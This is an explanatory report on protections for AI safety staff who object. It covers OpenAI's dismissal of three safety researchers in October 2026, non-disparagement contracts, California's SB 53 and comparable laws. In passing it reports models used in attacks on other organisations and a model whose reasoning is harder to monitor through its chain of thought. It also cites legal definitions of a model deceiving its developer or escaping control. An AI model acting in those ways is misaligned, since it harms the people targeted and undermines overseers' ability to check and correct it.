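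When Leike left OpenAI for its competitor Anthropic, he strengthened a company that he presumably thought was more careful. If enough researchers did the same, developers would have to compete for staff by being safer. But this only works if at least one competitor is good enough, and Coxon, who made the same move for similar reasons, later left Anthropic too.

Hirschman also saw that people can't fully leave an organisation whose failures affect everyone. A safety researcher who resigns will still live with whatever the company builds. That can persuade people to stay too long, because they feel more needed as things get worse. Kokotajlo thought he had probably done some good at OpenAI, but he had been considering leaving before the company's boardroom crisis of November 2023, and he later regretted waiting until April 2024.

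## What protects safety staff who object?

California law protects safety staff at frontier developers who report a serious danger to a manager or to certain public authorities. It doesn't clearly protect those who give the same information to a journalist or an outside safety organisation, and it excludes most contractors. This gap matters more now that safety staff work closely with outside evaluators. Since 2024 OpenAI has dismissed at least five researchers over alleged leaks or mishandled information.

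### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety, and each had publicly voiced concerns the month before. Korbak, for example, had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

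OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Safety staff monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so a model that reasons without writing is harder to check.

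Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had sent Ryan Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had worked on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says the investigators named him as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

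The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.

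Balesni had been promoting an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing the proposal. OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. The Associated Press (2026) reported that he thinks the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests".

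Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

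On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They deny being the source of The Information's story and say that it damaged their work. They ask OpenAI to embed outside evaluators, as it promised, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it, so he had to judge for himself what he could share.

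OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies, and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in the letter. It did not say what the breach was. In the statement, which the Financial Express quotes in full, OpenAI also claimed that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it agreed that the whole industry needed to commit to keeping models monitorable.

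Neither account has been tested in public. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. Disappearing messages would also make it hard for either side to prove what the researchers shared, although Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Public criticism alone seems an unlikely reason for the dismissals, since hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed a letter calling for slower AI development. But the company has given shifting explanations, has not said which rule anyone broke, and simultaneously dismissed three of the people most involved in outside scrutiny.

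A clear rule would have made the dispute easier to judge. Anthropic, for example, tells its staff to share information with METR's embedded evaluators except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Under that rule, a researcher would know that they could discuss a test result with METR but not a new architecture.

### What has happened since

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers. They requested answers by 13 November, but it is unclear whether OpenAI gave any.

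The same letter cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives answered that quick testing was necessary to keep to the release schedule. If the report is accurate, the employees used the internal route that companies recommend and were right, but the company still didn't fix the problem in time.

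Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened, and METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. But staff may have become more reluctant to talk to such organisations. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to speak to outsiders or raise safety concerns.

California also sued OpenAI in November over its models' attacks on other organisations. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not whistleblower law, so the case may never establish why the three lost their jobs.

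### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

By February 2026 OpenAI had dismissed a policy executive who had opposed its plan to allow adult content in ChatGPT. The company accused her of discrimination, which she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised at work. Nobody has shown publicly that OpenAI dismissed her for objecting, or that the discrimination took place.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov. The company accused both of leaking information, but Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that what they had allegedly leaked was unclear.

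Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had removed sensitive details from a planning document about safety and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about preparing for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He had also sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was why it was dismissing him rather than just warning him. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

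Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document, so the dispute is about whether its contents were confidential and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for doing the same. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a newsletter by thezvi, suggests that this case may explain why the company said so little in 2026, because giving Aschenbrenner a specific reason had made OpenAI look worse.

### Contracts that stop people criticising a company

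A confidentiality agreement bars employees from revealing company secrets, while a non-disparagement clause bars them from criticising the company, even when they use only public information.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also barred them from revealing that it existed. Signing would have stopped a former employee from publicly calling a launch reckless, and anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported him as saying that he had given up equity to remain free to criticise the company.

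Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that it should never have been in the documents. Later that month the company removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. The threat may still have kept people quiet, because former staff had no way of knowing that OpenAI wouldn't carry it out.

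Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and changed its practice in 2024. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025 says that any such clause will not stop people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists. The policy still lets the company restrict other criticism, such as complaints about how it treats its staff.

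In October 2026, Andreas Kirsch, a Google DeepMind researcher who had resigned over Google's military work, posted part of a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024 and said it forbade criticism forever. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some staff in Britain then found the same clause in their own contracts. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has since dropped the lifelong restriction for new hires but has not changed existing contracts.

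British law already limits such a clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of a worker's contract that would prevent a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety. An employee told The Washington Post that an unenforceable clause could still intimidate people. The Act may also not protect a researcher who wants to criticise a military contract, because disagreeing with a company's policy is not the same as disclosing wrongdoing.

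### Whom SB 53 protects

California's main protection for AI safety staff is in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, which also contains the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

The law gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a theft of model weights that causes injury or damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

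A preparedness researcher almost certainly qualifies under SB 53's definition, and a permanent red-teamer who tests biological safeguards probably does too. A trust-and-safety analyst who handles romance scams probably doesn't. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the definition could cover most staff whose work relates to AI safety, or only a small team, and that courts may have to decide.

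To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the state's frontier AI law (for example, by not following its own published safety framework) or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could foreseeably contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count.

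Under SB 53, the employee can report the problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The developer can't punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it. But the law doesn't explicitly protect going to the press, even in an emergency.

Other employees rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects staff who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 gave companies new legal duties, so this older rule covers more kinds of report than it used to. A software engineer could now report, for example, that their employer had published a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

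Neither rule normally covers contractors, so outside red-teamers and contracted content reviewers are among the least protected people in safety work. A full-time contractor who has worked for a company for a long time might persuade a court that they were really an employee. SB 53 does not protect third-party evaluators either, so a company could end an evaluator's contract after the evaluator made an unwelcome report to the government.

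### What a dismissed employee can win

SB 53 makes it easier for employees to win in court. They have to show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Before granting relief, the judge must consider whether the company's behaviour would frighten other safety staff into silence. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

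The Institute for Law & AI puts the state's penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, less than two weeks' salary for someone earning $285,000 a year. A company faces greater risks from the employee's lawsuit, which can include a claim for damages, and from having to explain the dismissal in public.

### An evaluator who shares test results

Suppose an evaluator at a large AI developer in San Francisco finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Her manager thinks the safeguards are adequate, and the launch is two weeks away. She sends her results to a non-profit that tests AI models, and the company fires her for breaching confidentiality.

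She is probably a covered employee, since her job is to assess this kind of risk. Her results may also give her reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger, although the company would argue that its safeguards make a catastrophe unlikely. But SB 53 doesn't protect her for telling the non-profit, even if she meant well and her results are accurate, because the non-profit isn't one of the recipients the law covers.

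The result could be different if she had sent the same file to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is probably a "federal authority". The UK's AI Security Institute does similar tests but isn't a federal authority. If she had sent the file to the attorney general, she would have a strong claim.

Now suppose she had also warned her manager in writing a week earlier that the launch could lead to mass deaths. That warning is a protected disclosure. If the company dismissed her, she could argue that the warning was part of the reason, and the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the leak alone. That would be easy to prove if the company had a clear written rule and had dismissed others for similar leaks, but much harder if colleagues routinely shared test results with the same non-profit and kept their jobs.

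If the company had hired the non-profit to evaluate the model and her manager had authorised the exchange, she wouldn't have broken a rule. But SB 53 wouldn't treat the conversation as a protected disclosure, so the company could tell her to stop talking to the evaluator without breaking that part of the law.

Korbak and Balesni would face a similar problem if they relied on SB 53. The law probably wouldn't protect their messages to METR or Greenblatt, but it might protect their warnings to managers. They would have to persuade a court that losing the ability to monitor models was a specific and substantial danger rather than a worrying research trend.

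### New York, the EU and federal proposals

New York already has a broader general law, section 740 of its Labor Law. It protects current and former employees, and some independent contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum of 50 victims. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes safety duties on frontier developers but has no whistleblower section of its own.

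EU law is the broadest on who can report and to whom. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Protecting relatives would be useful in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI. The Directive also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. But it covers only people whose work falls under the law of an EU country, which excludes most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

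US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover contractors and former staff nationwide, and it would protect reports about dangers to public safety even when no law had been broken. An employee who won a case under it could get their job back with double back pay.

Another federal proposal could weaken SB 53. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in late 2026 would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, according to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. Even if California's ban on retaliation survived, employees would have fewer kinds of state-law violations to report.

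| Law | Who can report | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the frontier AI law | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| **California, section 1102.5** | All employees | Suspected breaches of any law | Government agencies, managers, some colleagues |
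| **New York, section 740** | Employees, former employees, some contractors | Suspected breaches of law; substantial and specific public danger | Supervisors and public bodies |
| **EU Whistleblower Directive** | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company, authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| **Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed)** | Employees, former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; substantial and specific public danger | Federal agencies, Congress, managers |

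### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

The quarterly reports give the board a second source of information, as internal auditors would. But a manager can easily guess who made an anonymous complaint about a virology result if only four people have seen it, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out. An employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause to believe it.

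OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024 and runs a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. A published policy lets staff check the rules, or show them to a lawyer, without alerting the company.

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches of its safety framework anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised a route to the board for complaints about the officer. But the officer, Jared Kaplan, also ran research, so some reports would have been about his own work. Google says its staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated channels, but Kirsch says he made a formal disclosure about the non-disparagement clause in September 2026 and nothing changed. Google acted only after the clause became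 public. Much less is known about how Meta and xAI handle such reports.

### Open letters

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. Their most ambitious request was that companies not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

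SB 53 later turned part of this into law by requiring an anonymous channel and protecting reports to the government. It left out the independent expert body and the right to go public. Those two provisions would have given the imagined evaluator a much better case.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, had many more signatories and addressed policy, not employees' rights. Its signatories asked the US government to pace AI development, and wanted an international effort so that safety research could keep up. Wang, who says she coined the term "pacing" in this sense, counted 1,386 signatories and guessed they were 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. Korbak and colleagues say 394 of them worked at OpenAI.

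A company can't easily dismiss 394 people, so signing such a letter is safer than objecting alone. California law also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which may include petitioning the government. But signing the letter doesn't protect anything else a signatory does. Wang lost her job about two months after signing, though no public evidence shows that her signature was the reason.

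The letter helped make slowing down a respectable position inside the companies, and Altman and Dario Amodei both endorsed pacing in September. Jacob Coxon's resignation and the summer's attacks probably mattered more to the timing. The signatories had limited power because they hadn't threatened to do anything if the companies carried on as before.

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 that threatening to quit can work. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, about 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign, and many said they would otherwise leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within days. But those employees wanted to save the company, and many had shares whose value depended on it. Staff who threatened to walk out until a launch was safe would lose money, and they would need the support of many colleagues who don't work on safety.
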